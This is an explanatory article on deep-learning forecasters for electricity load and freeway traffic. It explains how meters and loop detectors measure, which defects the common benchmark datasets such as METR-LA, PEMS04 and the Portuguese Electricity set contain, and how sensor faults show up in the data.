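# Deep learning for electricity load and traffic forecasting: how corrupted sensor and meter data affect reliability

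## What do load and traffic forecasters predict, and from what data?

Short-term load forecasting predicts how much electricity a household, a district or a whole grid will draw over the coming minutes to days. Short-term traffic forecasting predicts how many vehicles will pass a point on a road, and how fast, usually within the next hour or so. Both rely on long records of past measurements from electricity meters or from sensors in the road surface. Researchers in both fields now often use deep learning, meaning neural networks of several layers whose numerical settings are learned from these records. When an instrument fails, for example because a meter loses its radio link or a wire in the asphalt breaks, the data file may still keep filling with numbers. How much harm this does depends on which numbers are wrong and on whether they reach the model during training, testing or operational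 use.

### Electricity load

Load, or demand, is the power that customers draw at a given place. FERC's *2024 Energy Primer* (2024), a handbook from the US federal energy regulator, distinguishes power, a rate measured in watts, from energy, which is that rate added up over time and measured in watt-hours. A household meter records energy, so its readings give only the average load over each interval. If it logs 0.5 kilowatt-hours over half an hour, the average load was 1 kilowatt (kW), but the reading doesn't show the brief peak from a kettle that ran for three of those minutes.

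Forecasters need data from advanced meters, the US term for meters that record consumption at least hourly and send their readings to the energy company at least daily. US utilities had 128.4 million of them in December 2023, out of 167.2 million meters in all, according to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025). In 2007 they had 6.7 million. Coverage is uneven, at 90.1% in Texas and its neighbours and 25.4% in New England. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that most such meters take a reading every 15 minutes to an hour. Readings sent only once a day are good for training a forecaster but of little help in predicting the next hour.

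A single household's load is harder to predict than a group's, because one oven can double it. In the low-voltage network, a feeder (the cable that runs from a local substation to its customers) serves about 50 households on average. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (Haben, Arora and colleagues, 2021) shows with data from an Irish meter trial that the daily curve becomes fairly smooth above roughly 100 households. The percentage error of a forecast often falls as feeder size increases, following a power law. Researchers who lack substation readings tend to add up household meters instead. Haben and colleagues caution that this sum does not represent a real feeder's load well, because a feeder also supplies street lights and cameras, and its connections can change over time.

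Nobody meters the load of a whole grid directly. In the United States, it is calculated by each balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in its area. The authority subtracts the net flow out to neighbouring areas from the metered output of its power stations, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the hourly figures that the authorities file with the government. If the stations produce 10,000 megawatt-hours in an hour and 500 flow out, demand is 9,500. The calculation typically leaves out rooftop solar panels, so it misses the load that they serve on the spot. A faulty reading from any meter at the stations or on the border lines also makes the total wrong.

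Grid operators use load forecasts to decide which power stations to run. According to FERC, the operator of a wholesale market forecasts the next day's energy needs and picks the cheapest mix of offers that covers them, then revises the plan every few minutes during the day. Engineers call the choice of which stations to start "unit commitment", and IEEE's topic page *Load forecasting* associates it with forecasts from one hour to one week ahead. An inaccurate day-ahead forecast can raise the day's operating costs or, at worst, force the operator to cut customers off (Wang and Wu, 2017, *Improving economic values of day-ahead load forecasts to real-time power system operations*).

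### Flow, occupancy and speed

The standard road sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of a few turns of wire buried in a traffic lane. California's loops are about six feet across and lie an inch below the surface, according to *Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS)* (Chen, 2003), which describes the system that collects the state's freeway data. An electronics unit in a roadside cabinet feeds the coil with alternating current. When a vehicle is above the coil, small circulating currents, called eddy currents, form in its metal and lower the coil's inductance. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) explains that the iron in the engine raises the inductance, but by less. The detector switches from 0 to 1 when the inductance drops below a threshold, and switches back when the vehicle has gone.

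Flow and occupancy both come from that on-off signal. Flow is the number of pulses in a period, and occupancy is the share of the period that the signal is at 1. A sample record in Chen has 17 vehicles in one lane and an occupancy of 0.0887. Over a 30-second period, that is 2,040 vehicles an hour, with a vehicle above the coil for about 2.7 seconds. According to FHWA's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022), loops count more accurately than the other common sensors, and rain and snow hardly affect them, but repairing one requires closing the lane.

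Speed is more awkward. Two loops a known distance apart give it directly: with 12 feet between them, a car that trips the second loop 0.136 seconds after the first is doing 60 miles an hour. When Chen wrote, though, most Californian loops were single ones, and for these PeMS has to estimate:

speed = flow × average vehicle length ÷ occupancy

The average vehicle length is usually assumed to be a constant, such as 20 feet. For the sample record, that gives a speed of 87 miles an hour, while 16 feet gives 70. The true average varies with the mix of cars and lorries, and the detector's sensitivity also affects the result, so PeMS estimates the length separately for each place and time. The resulting speed is still an estimate. When Caltrans, the state's transport department, introduced a new speed algorithm with version 14 of PeMS, it also recalculated the historical speeds, according to its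 *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*. A forecaster trained on archived speeds is therefore learning, in part, to predict the output of another model.

PeMS now draws on nearly 40,000 detectors. According to Chen, a central computer polls the roadside cabinets every 30 seconds over phone lines, fibre or radio, and PeMS averages the results over five minutes. National Academies Press' *Supplemental Materials for Uninterrupted Flow Facilities* lists a field in each five-minute record for the percentage of lane readings that were observed rather than imputed (estimated from other readings). The archive therefore contains imputed values by design, and a researcher who drops this field can no longer tell which ones they are.

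According to FHWA, traffic managers use detector data to run signals, control ramps and freeway lanes, and spot incidents. With a forecast, they can adjust these controls some minutes before a jam forms. PeMS also predicts travel times so drivers can choose a route before they set out.

### The forecasting problem in numbers

Load and traffic forecasting are much the same problem once the readings are in a file. One example is a feeder that serves about fifty houses, with one reading an hour from noon to 23:00. The loads in this example are invented round numbers, to keep the arithmetic easy.

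| Hour | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (kW) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Normalised | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Part | train | train | train | train | train | train | train | train | valid. | valid. | test | test |

Gasparin, Lukovic and Alippi (2021) give the usual formulation in *Deep learning for time series forecasting*. The forecaster takes a fixed number of the latest readings, called the input window, and predicts a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. The targets are the readings later recorded for those steps. With a window of three hours and a horizon of two, the first training example has 40, 20 and 40 as its input and 50 and 40 as its targets. The next example starts an hour later, with 20, 40 and 50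 as its input and 40 and 50 as its targets. The eight training hours yield four such examples. Real forecasters have far longer records, and many also use the weather forecast and the calendar.

Designers split the data in time order. They train the forecaster on the earliest part, compare settings such as window length on the validation part, and keep the last part for a final test. Shuffling the hours at random would let the forecaster train on data from 22:00 and then predict 21:00, using later data it would not have in practice.

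The normalised row shows the readings rescaled, because neural networks train more easily on numbers near zero. The eight training readings have a mean of 50 kW and a standard deviation of 20 kW, so subtracting 50 and dividing by 20 gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The validation and test readings are rescaled with the same two numbers, because using their own mean would leak information about the future.

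Training searches for the settings, or weights, that make the model's errors on the training examples small. The computer works out how the overall error would change if each weight moved slightly, adjusts all the weights a little to lower the error, and repeats this many times. The error is commonly measured as the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between prediction and target. Researchers also report results using the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of those differences before squaring.

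Suppose the trained forecaster gets the readings 90, 80 and 60 and predicts 54 and 38 kW for the two test hours. The targets are 50 and 30 kW, so the errors are 4 and 8 kW. The MAE is (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6 kW and the MSE is (16 + 64) ÷ 2 = 40. If all 12 kW of error had fallen on one hour, the MAE would still be 6 but the MSE would be 72. A few large errors can dominate the MSE, which matters when the data contain extreme values. In normalised units, the original MAE and MSE are 0.3 and 0.1. Many papers report errors in these units, and readers can't convert them back to kilowatts without the standard deviation.

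### The model families

The simplest forecasters are linear, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the readings in the window. The older statistical methods of load forecasting are linear, and Gasparin and colleagues identify the assumption of linearity as the main shortcoming of these methods. A neural network stacks several layers of weighted sums and passes each layer's results through a non-linear function, so doubling an input doesn't necessarily double its effect.

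Recurrent networks read the window one step at a time, updating a running summary with each reading. The two common versions, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old summary to keep. Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights along the window, so they pick up the same local pattern, such as a morning rise, wherever it occurs. A transformer compares the steps of the window with one another and computes from the readings how much weight to give each step. Graph neural networks treat sensors as points in a network, joined by roads or by similarity, and combine each sensor's information with that of its neighbours. Traffic researchers usually pair them with one of the other designs to handle time. A time-series foundation model is a large forecaster, pretrained on many datasets, that a user can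 apply to a new dataset without further training.

In practice, one forecasting system can include several of these model families. *eForecaster*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, describes the software that Alibaba has deployed in seven Chinese provinces since October 2021, which includes LSTMs, convolutional networks, transformers and several methods that are not neural networks.

Models in each family can also be either coupled or independent, a distinction that matters more once sensors start to fail. A coupled model uses readings from other sensors when it predicts for one of them, while an independent model predicts each sensor from its own history alone. Coupling is useful on a freeway because a queue grows backwards from a bottleneck, so the loop nearest the bottleneck registers the jam some minutes before it shows up in the readings of the next loop upstream. But coupling also means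 that a broken loop can distort its neighbour's forecast. Independent models avoid this at the moment of forecasting, but most of them share one set of weights across all sensors, so a bad channel (the series of readings from one sensor) can still influence the others through training.

### Where a fault can sit

The effect of one wrong number in the feeder's record depends on where it falls. If the 17:00 reading in the training data never arrived, the file might show 0 in place of 50. Because the window slides, that zero appears in three of the four training examples, twice as a target and once as an input. It also lowers the training mean from 50 to about 44 kW and raises the standard deviation from 20 to 26, which changes every normalised value in the table. Wang and colleagues warn that anomalous training data can bias a model or make the fitting fail. Zhu and colleagues often met noisy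 and missing data when forecasting total city load, and they report that these hurt most of their machine-learning models.

If the training data is clean and the zero is instead in the test data, at 23:00, when the true load was 30 kW, the forecaster still predicts 54 and 38 kW. But its MAE rises from 6 to 21 kW and its MSE from 40 to 730, because the second prediction is compared with the zero rather than the true load. The scores no longer measure the forecaster's accuracy.

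A fault can also appear after deployment, in the live input. Suppose a forecaster was trained on sound data and its test score is accurate, but the 21:00 reading drops out one evening and the input window contains 90, 80 and 0. Normalised, that zero is −2.5, well below the lowest value in the training data, −1.5, so the network's response is unpredictable. The true value of the quantity being forecast isn't known yet, so the operator may have to act on the forecast before the error shows. Live data are also used for later training. The systems that Zhu and colleagues describe pull real-time load from the grid's data centre and run both forecasting and training as scheduled tasks, so a bad reading that spoils tonight's forecast can also enter the next round of training unless a cleaning step catches it.

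## Which datasets are the models trained and compared on, and what defects do they contain?

Researchers compare forecasting models on benchmarks, which are public datasets that many groups use for training and testing so that readers can compare forecast errors across papers. Many studies use the same few datasets. To make each one, someone selected sensors and dates from a much larger record and decided what values to put in the gaps. These choices, which the released files rarely document, determine which faults are in the data used to train and test the models.

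The table's dates and counts for most of the traffic datasets come from a comparison in *LargeST* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the Californian dataset of that name. *XXLTraffic* (2024) covers a longer period of Californian records than LargeST, and *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the end of 2025.

Trindade (2015) published the electricity dataset *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* through the data repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a forecaster called LSTNet, along with the 321-client Electricity set, made from Trindade's file, and the 862-sensor Traffic set. In *Real-E*, Shao, Färber and colleagues (2025) compiled a much larger European set and compared it with older ones, including the ETT files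 of electricity transformer recordings.

| Dataset | Place | Dates | Sensors or series | Interval | Quantity | Missing readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Los Angeles County | 1 Mar–27 Jun 2012 | 207 | 5 min | speed | 8.11% |
| PEMS-BAY | San Francisco Bay Area | 1 Jan–30 Jun 2017 | 325 | 5 min | speed | 0.02% |
| PEMS03 | north central California | 1 Sep–30 Nov 2018 | 358 | 5 min | flow | not stated |
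| PEMS04 | San Francisco Bay Area | 1 Jan–28 Feb 2018 | 307 | 5 min | flow | filled, share not stated |
| PEMS07 | Los Angeles area | 1 May–6 Aug 2017 | 883 | 5 min | flow | not stated |
| PEMS08 | San Bernardino | 1 Jul–31 Aug 2016 | 170 | 5 min | flow | filled, share not stated |
| Traffic | San Francisco Bay Area | 2015–2016 | 862 | 1 hour | occupancy | not stated |
| LargeST | California | 2017–2021 | 8,600 | 5 min | flow | left in, share not stated |
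| XXLTraffic, as extended | nine Californian districts | up to 1999–2025 | 19,672 in 2025 | 5 min | flow | not stated |
| UCI electricity | Portugal | 2011–2014 | 370 | 15 min | load | "none", but see below |
| Electricity | Portugal | 2012–2014 | 321 | 1 hour | energy used | not stated |
| ETT | China | 20 months | 2 transformers | 15 min or 1 hour | load and oil temperature | not stated |
| Real-E | 39 European countries | 2014–2024 | many per country | mostly 15 min or 1 hour | load, generation, prices and more | series with many gaps dropped |

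### From the roadside to the released file

METR-LA and PEMS-BAY both date from *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017), which also introduced the DCRNN model. METR-LA contains speed readings from 207 loop detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, and PEMS-BAY contains readings from 325 PeMS sensors in the Bay Area. Both sets combine the readings into five-minute values. The paper's description of the data gives no criterion for selecting these sensors.

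METR-LA records missing readings as a speed of zero. Torch Spatiotemporal, a software library that packages common datasets, lists 8.11% of the readings as missing, or about 575,000 of 7.1 million. Its loading code counts every zero as missing and by default replaces it with the sensor's last non-zero speed. A real zero, from a queue that stood still for five minutes, would also be replaced. The library keeps a mask, a second table of the same size that marks which readings it counts as real. The raw file still contains the zeros, so two groups that both train on METR-LA may be using different values.

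By comparison, PEMS-BAY is missing only 0.02% of its values, but that figure doesn't measure how often its loop detectors failed. The first half of 2017 contains 52,128 five-minute steps, and *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) gives the dataset 16,941,600 data points, exactly 52,128 for each of its 325 sensors. Liu and colleagues list 52,116 steps, 12 (0.02%) fewer. Those 12 steps are probably the hour that California's clocks skipped on 12 March. PeMS records already include imputed values, so the dataset probably contains imputed speeds.

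This could also affect how difficult the two sets appear. DCRNN's mean absolute error one hour ahead was 3.60 miles an hour on METR-LA and 2.07 on PEMS-BAY. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* attributes the difference to the complicated traffic of Los Angeles, which may well be the main reason. But imputed speeds are usually smoother than measured ones, and so easier to predict, while METR-LA's zeros distort the input windows even when the scoring leaves them out. The published errors alone are not enough to separate these effects.

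The numbers in PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 refer to Caltrans districts. PEMS04 was cut from 3,848 detectors to 307 by removing those considered redundant, until neighbouring ones were more than 3.5 miles apart. The same rule cut PEMS08 from 1,979 detectors to 170. Gaps in both datasets were then filled by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line from the last reading before a gap to the first one after it. The released files don't mark the filled values. PEMS03 and PEMS07 came out later, with a description that gives their dates and sensor counts but no rule for choosing sensors or filling gaps.

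Removing detectors in this way leaves a coupled model with fewer neighbouring sensors to use. Liu and colleagues count an average of only 1.0 to 1.6 connections per sensor in these four datasets, against 23.4 in LargeST, and argue that such sparse networks limit what a model can learn from neighbouring sensors. Part of the difference comes from how each team defined the connections. Even so, a model tested on PEMS04 has few close neighbours to make up for a dead sensor, and few through which a bad reading could spread. On the full network, neighbouring sensors could compensate more for a dead sensor, but bad readings could also spread further.

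Published dates for some traffic datasets are inconsistent. PEMS07 has 28,224 time steps, or 98 days, which matches the range of 1 May to 6 August 2017 in Liu and colleagues' table. A survey, *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021), dates the same 883 sensors to May and June 2012. Those dates belong to PeMSD7(M) and PeMSD7(L), two other sets from the same district, which have 228 and 1,026 sensors and cover weekdays only. *GAS-PFN* (Natter, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives May to August 2017 for PEMS07 and lists 28,224 steps, but four full months would take 35,424. It also ends PEMS-BAY in May, as the original DCRNN paper does, but lists enough rows to reach the end of June.

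Such slips matter to anyone who wants to check a suspicious reading against the PeMS archive or add weather and holidays to the inputs. May 1 was a Tuesday in 2012 and a Monday in 2017, so calendar features based on the wrong year would give a forecaster weekdays that are all off by one.

The published description of the 862-sensor Traffic dataset contains a similar error. *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* describes it as 48 months of hourly data from 2015 and 2016, but its 17,544 hours cover exactly 24 months.

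Liu and colleagues document their choices better. For LargeST, they began with 18,954 detectors and kept those on the main carriageway, except any that lacked coordinates or stood very far from the others. This left 8,600 sensors, or 45% of the total. They kept sensors with many missing values and left the gaps open so that users could decide how to fill them, though they suggested a standard interpolation function. This keeps the data closer to what the sensors recorded, but results from papers that use LargeST are comparable only if the papers fill its gaps in the same way.

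Gaps in the yearly files of the XXLTraffic family were filled without documentation. According to Yin and colleagues, the earlier processing repeated the last reading forward through a gap, used later readings to fill whatever remained, and wrote zero where neither was available. Users of the filled files can't tell an empty road from a lost record. Filling gaps with later readings also means that a forecasting model could receive inputs that no operator would have had at the time. For their 2026 benchmark, Yin and colleagues went back to the daily records, rebuilt the periods they needed and stored a mask with them.

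### Zeros in the electricity files

Trindade's dataset gives the load of each of 370 clients in kilowatts every 15 minutes for four years, a total of 140,256 rows. The dataset page describes three kinds of value that do not reflect ordinary consumption, so its statement that the data have no missing values is true only in the sense that every cell contains a number.

The first defect affects clients who joined after 2011. The file shows zeros for them until their records begin, and these zeros could last for months or years. To a forecaster, this looks like a building that used no power and then came into full use from one reading to the next.

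The other defects come from daylight saving time. The file has 96 readings for every day, including the 23-hour day in March and the 25-hour day in October when the clocks change. On the March day, the readings between 1:00 and 2:00 are zero for all clients. On the October day, the readings in that slot contain the consumption of two hours. A client with a steady load of 100 kW would therefore appear to draw nothing for that hour in March and 200 kW in October.

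The clock errors affect only about 0.02% of the rows, so they hardly change an average forecast error, but they affect every client at once. If a researcher adds up the clients to imitate the load of a district, the total drops to zero for an hour each spring. A coupled model receives zeros in all its channels during that hour. The zeros for clients that joined late are probably far more numerous, though the page doesn't give their share.

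The 321-client version is the one usually called Electricity. Its makers converted the readings to hourly consumption and kept 2012 to 2014. The data description doesn't explain why 49 clients were dropped. Leaving out 2011 removes a year in which every late joiner has zeros, and the 49 missing clients may have joined even later, but this is a guess. The set has 26,304 hours, exactly three full years, so it still includes the clock-change hours. Unless somebody corrected them without saying so, each client still has three empty hours and three doubled ones.

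The LSTNet paper plots one of these clients, whose recorded consumption rises suddenly after about 1,000 hours. The full model follows the new level, but a version without its linear part does not. The paper treats the jump as a real change in consumption and the result as evidence that the linear part helps. The change may be real, for example because a factory started a new production line, but a change in how the meter's readings were scaled would look the same. The dataset has no notes on individual clients that could show which explanation is correct.

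The ETT files are shorter, with 14,400 hourly steps or 57,600 quarter-hourly ones covering 20 months, according to Shao and colleagues. The usual target is the temperature of the oil in a transformer, which depends on the load, the weather and how quickly the oil heats up. Papers often group ETT with load data, but a low error on it is only indirect evidence of how well a model forecasts load.

Real-E draws on the public data platform of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. It combines load with generation, prices and cross-border flows for up to ten years. Shao and colleagues excluded series with "substantial missing values" and refer readers to their online repository for details. This makes the remaining series easier to align, but it also removes the places and power sources with the worst reporting. The paper's model comparison uses German and French generation,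 so it doesn't test load forecasts on the new data.

### The audit behind PEMSB-3V

A forecasting model might do better with flow, occupancy and speed together than with flow alone. To test this in *RiskTraf*, Wang and Liu (2026) first checked which public traffic datasets contain usable values for each variable. They found most of them unsuitable, so they built a replacement, PEMSB-3V, from PeMS records.

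Some traffic datasets don't include all three of flow, speed and occupancy. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain only speed, and LargeST contains only flow. PEMS03 and PEMS07 have codes for the time of day and the day of the week in place of speed and occupancy. These codes are not the result of detector failure, and they can even help a forecaster, since traffic varies with the time and day. But a study that mistakes them for measurements might report that speed data improve flow forecasts when the model received only time and day codes alongside the flow data.

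PEMS04 and PEMS08 contain speeds, but Wang and Liu found some that are physically implausible. Some records show a positive speed when the flow is zero. Occupancy is also zero on an empty road, so the PeMS formula for single loops gives no speed. That speed must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a default value or a filled gap, which suggests a fault in the processing, not in the road sensor. Wang and Liu also found that the range of speeds is cut off at the low end. If so, the worst jams look milder in these files than they were.

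The paper's audit found these faults, but the paper doesn't report how many records have them. At least one entry in its overview is also questionable. It lists the 862-sensor Traffic set as having usable flow data and unusable occupancy data, but the paper that released the set describes its contents as occupancy rates.

In their audit, Wang and Liu mark the flow readings in all four older PEMS datasets as usable, which is reassuring for studies that use only flow. Natter and colleagues, for instance, use only the first channel in each file, which is flow, and so avoid the doubtful channels.

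To build their replacement for PEMS03, Wang and Liu started with 1,708 sensor IDs and ended with 1,013 points on the map. They recorded the first check that each rejected sensor failed:

| Check | Sensor IDs removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | – | 1,708 |
| No descriptive record in PeMS | 41 | 1,667 |
| Missing or invalid coordinates | 2 | 1,665 |
| Invalid segment length or number of lanes | 0 | 1,665 |
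| On a ramp or connecting road | 626 | 1,039 |
| Duplicate of another record, merged | 26 | 1,013 |

Wang and Liu removed or merged 695 sensor entries, 41% of the total, without checking any traffic readings in these steps. Of these, 626 were on ramps and connecting roads, which they left out because they wanted only main carriageways and carpool lanes. Those detectors may have worked perfectly. Another 43 had incomplete paperwork, which makes a sensor hard to place on a map but doesn't show that its readings are wrong. The 26 merged entries were duplicates with the same location, direction and type.

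A separate procedure for checking the readings drops detectors whose records fall below a completeness threshold, removes malformed time stamps and interpolates only short gaps. The paper reports neither the threshold nor the number of detectors removed. To test whether the data were plausible, Wang and Liu plotted average speed against flow at low, medium and high occupancy. Speed generally fell as occupancy rose, as expected, because slower vehicles spend longer above the loop. This is good evidence that the columns are labelled correctly, but weaker evidence that individual detectors worked, because a few stuck ones would barely change averages taken over a thousand or more.

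### Which sensors are missing from the benchmarks

The rule about ramps in PEMS03 is harmless because it is public and unrelated to how well a detector works. Other rules favour reliable sensors. *A Spatial-Temporal Decomposition Based Deep Neural Network for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) uses 597 Bay Area sensors that had more than 90% of their values observed in the first half of 2016. This selection removed the sensors that failed most often from both training and testing. A traffic operator can't discard them so easily, since drivers still use those roads. The published error describes the better-maintained part of the network and is probably too low for the rest.

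Selection by age has a similar effect. For forecasts across gaps of a year or more, *XXLTraffic* uses only sensors that were among the first on the network and still report today. This lets researchers compare the same places over decades, but it excludes newer roads and detectors that broke permanently. Yin and colleagues add that the selected sensors may still be missing long stretches of data.

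Their own yearly lists avoid the bias towards old sensors but introduce a smaller one. For each year after a district's first, they list the stations that appear in the records of 1 January and use that list all year. A station with no record on that day is left out until the next January, even if it works for the rest of the year. The lists also don't show whether a station that disappears was removed or is just missing data.

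Yin and colleagues tested whether the choice of training sensors affects forecast errors on long-lived sensors, meaning those present in every year from 2018 to 2025. In two districts, they trained forecasters on either a fixed list of sensors or the changing yearly lists. Errors on the long-lived sensors differed by less than 1% in either direction. The experiment does not show how well the models do on sensors that a stricter selection would have left out.

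They also compared seven methods across nine districts, first on all sensors and then only on sensors absent from the previous year's list. Online-AN had the lowest average error on the full set in eight districts. Online-NN did worse than Online-AN on the full set in every district, but had the lowest error on the new sensors in six. Results varied too much between repeated runs to establish statistical significance. Still, the pattern suggests that the best model on a benchmark of long-established sensors might not be the best one for an expanding network.

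### Old data, mostly from one state

New papers still use the old datasets. Natter and colleagues tested their 2026 forecaster on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and the four PEMS sets, against five other pretrained models, including the recent foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The newest reading in those six datasets dates from November 2018, and METR-LA is from 2012. In 2025, Shao and colleagues still included the 321-client electricity set, which ends in 2014, as a point of comparison.

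New models are tested on the same data as older ones because their errors mean little without earlier results for comparison. But all six traffic files predate the pandemic, which changed travel enough for Liu and colleagues to restrict their analysis of traffic patterns to 2019. The files are also short. PEMS04 covers 59 days of one winter. A detector that loses sensitivity over a year would show almost no change in that time, so a benchmark of this length can't test how a forecaster copes with slow drift. LargeST and XXLTraffic are long enough in principle, but Yin and colleagues' benchmark uses only the first 31 stored days of each year, which means January if the archive is complete.

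Every traffic set in the table is from California, though XXLTraffic also includes hourly data from 27 sensors in New South Wales, Australia. All the Californian sets except METR-LA come through PeMS, so they share its rules for estimating speeds and filling gaps. A model that works well with data processed under those rules may still do badly on another agency's data, where a failed detector might produce a blank, an error code or a frozen value. The sets also cover freeways almost exclusively. City streets have traffic lights, parked cars and often different sensors, so good results on PeMS data are weak evidence that a model will work there.

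Model rankings can reverse from one dataset to another. In Shao and colleagues' comparison of forecasting models, the graph network Graph WaveNet had nearly twice the mean absolute error of another graph network, FourierGNN, on the 321-client Electricity set (0.094 against 0.051, in normalised units). On German generation data, Graph WaveNet had the lower error (0.013 against 0.110). The setup may explain some of the reversal, because Shao and colleagues took the results for the older datasets from earlier papers and trained the models themselves only on the new data.

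## How do road detectors and electricity meters go wrong, and what does each fault look like in the data?

Many of the defects in the benchmark files began at the roadside or at the meter, but it is hard to tell from a file what broke. A run of zeros can come from an empty road at 3 a.m., a dead detector card or a cut phone line. Faults are easier to sort by what happens to the reading. In a value fault, only the number is wrong. In a timing fault, the number is correct but is recorded at the wrong time. In an availability fault, no measurement arrives, so a person or a program has to choose what to write in the empty cell.

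### Wrong values

In most loop faults, an on-off signal sticks or flickers. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007), which describes the statistical methods behind PeMS, repeats a list of such faults that goes back to 1976. A detector that is stuck off records no vehicles and zero occupancy, just like a working detector on an empty road. One that is stuck on records 100% occupancy, as if a vehicle were parked on the coil. It also records no vehicles, because the count goes up only when the signal switches from 0 to 1.

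A detector that hangs on keeps its signal at 1 after the vehicle has left. If this lasts through a whole 30-second period, the record shows positive occupancy and zero flow. Shorter hangs are harder to spot. In the sample record from the first section, an extra tenth of a second after each vehicle would raise the occupancy from 0.0887 to 0.145 and cut the estimated speed from 87 to 53 miles an hour.

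PeMS would correct part of this error when it estimates vehicle length. Bickel and colleagues assume that traffic flows freely at least 60% of the time, and they set a free-flow speed for each lane in advance. They use that speed, the count and the recorded occupancy to estimate an average vehicle length for each time of day. A constant hang makes this estimate too long, which cancels the error in free-flowing traffic but overcorrects it in a jam. If vehicles are 20 feet long, the free-flow speed is 65 miles an hour and the hang is the same tenth of a second, a jam moving at 20 miles an hour would appear in the data at about 26.

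Other faults make detectors miscount vehicles. A chattering detector switches on and off several times for one vehicle, pulse breakup records one long vehicle as two, and interference between neighbouring loops, called cross-talk, can trigger false counts. In *Optimal Detection of Faulty Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning*, Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2017) simulated steady overcounts of 3% to 7%, which an unsuitable sensitivity setting can cause, and steady undercounts of 7% to 13% from a saturated sensor. They chose these ranges for a simulation, so the figures don't show how large miscounts are in the field. If 100 vehicles passed, such detectors would record between 87 and 107, which would not look unusual in the data.

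Electricity meters can get stuck too, as road detectors do. A meter keeps a running total of energy, called a register, and the consumption in an interval is the difference between two register readings. If the register freezes, every difference is zero and the house seems to use no power. True zero consumption rarely lasts for days, since even an empty house usually has a fridge running. In systems that store the load itself, a frozen value appears as the same non-zero number repeated, such as 0.7 kW hour after hour.

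Gradual inaccuracy leaves no such pattern. In *Deep Learning Detection of Inaccurate Smart Electricity Meters*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied two residential areas in China whose household meters had a specified error of 2%. All the meters were new and apparently accurate, so the researchers added an error that grew by 1% of the reading each day, plus random noise. After 30 days, a household that used 10 kilowatt-hours a day would appear to use about 13. The researchers concede that 1% a day may be too large. Slower drift would look even more like the rising consumption of a family that was gradually buying more appliances.

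Each area in the study also had a master meter for its total supply, and the household meters usually added up to within 2% of it. Comparing the two gives an independent check, but it can miss a fault in a single meter. In an area of 100 similar households, one meter that reads 30% high raises the household sum by only 0.3%, well within the normal difference.

### Right values at the wrong time

A clock error shifts a whole series in time. Suppose the clock on the feeder from the first section's worked example is an hour fast, so the evening peak of 90 kW is recorded at 20:00 instead of 19:00. From 13:00 to 23:00, the recorded load differs from the true load by about 15 kW on average, more than twice the example forecaster's error of 6 kW. A check for implausible values would miss this error because the feeder really drew every recorded load. The clock changes in the Portuguese electricity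 data are easier to detect because they leave an hour of zeros in spring.

A clock error in a road detector can make a jam appear to spread in the wrong direction. Loop detectors in California are generally half a mile apart, and a queue that grows backwards at 10 miles an hour takes three minutes to cover that distance. If the downstream detector's clock is five minutes slow, it stamps its readings five minutes early, and the jam seems to take eight minutes to reach the next detector upstream. If the clock is five minutes fast, the jam appears upstream first. A coupled model would learn the wrong delay between the two detectors, or even the wrong direction.

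Gaps in communication also cause timing faults in meter data. A household with a steady load of 1 kW uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours every half hour. If three transmissions fail and the fourth gets through, the register will have risen by 2 kilowatt-hours since the last successful reading, and a simple program may record the four half hours as 0, 0, 0 and 2.0. The total and the bill are correct, but the file shows an hour and a half of no consumption followed by half an hour at 4 kW, which is high but possible for a household with an electric oven.

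If a meter stores its half-hourly readings during a communication outage and sends them once the link returns, the archive ends up complete, but forecasts made during the outage lacked those readings. A model later tested on the archive therefore gets better inputs than the live system had.

Processing can delay readings from perfectly healthy detectors. With only a few vehicles in a five-minute period, two or three lorries can throw off the speed estimate. Bickel and colleagues show a night when the raw estimate shot up to 120 miles an hour and then dropped to 30, while the true speed stayed near 64. To calm this, PeMS blends each new estimate with the previous smoothed value:

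weight of the new estimate = vehicles ÷ (vehicles + 50)

With 100 vehicles in five minutes, the new estimate gets two thirds of the weight. With 10, it gets a sixth, and the archived speed takes about 20 minutes to fall halfway to the new level after a sudden drop. If a crash slows the road at 2 a.m., the forecaster's training data will show a gradual decline even though traffic slowed abruptly.

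### No measurement at all

In *Health of California's Loop Detector System*, Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007) trace a loop detector reading from the coil to an electronic card in the roadside cabinet, then through a controller, a modem and a communication line to the district's traffic centre, which forwards a copy to the PeMS archive. Up to 20 controllers can share one phone line, so a single break can cut off data from 20 locations. In the San Francisco and Los Angeles districts, the system did not resend lost packets.

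Caltrans crews made 9,310 visits to suspect detectors in these two districts in about a year, and their notes show that the causes can be mundane. Some crews found an open loop, meaning a break in the wire. Others found a missing card, and one entry reads "new cabinet. no equipment". A quarter of the records from the San Francisco district give no cause.

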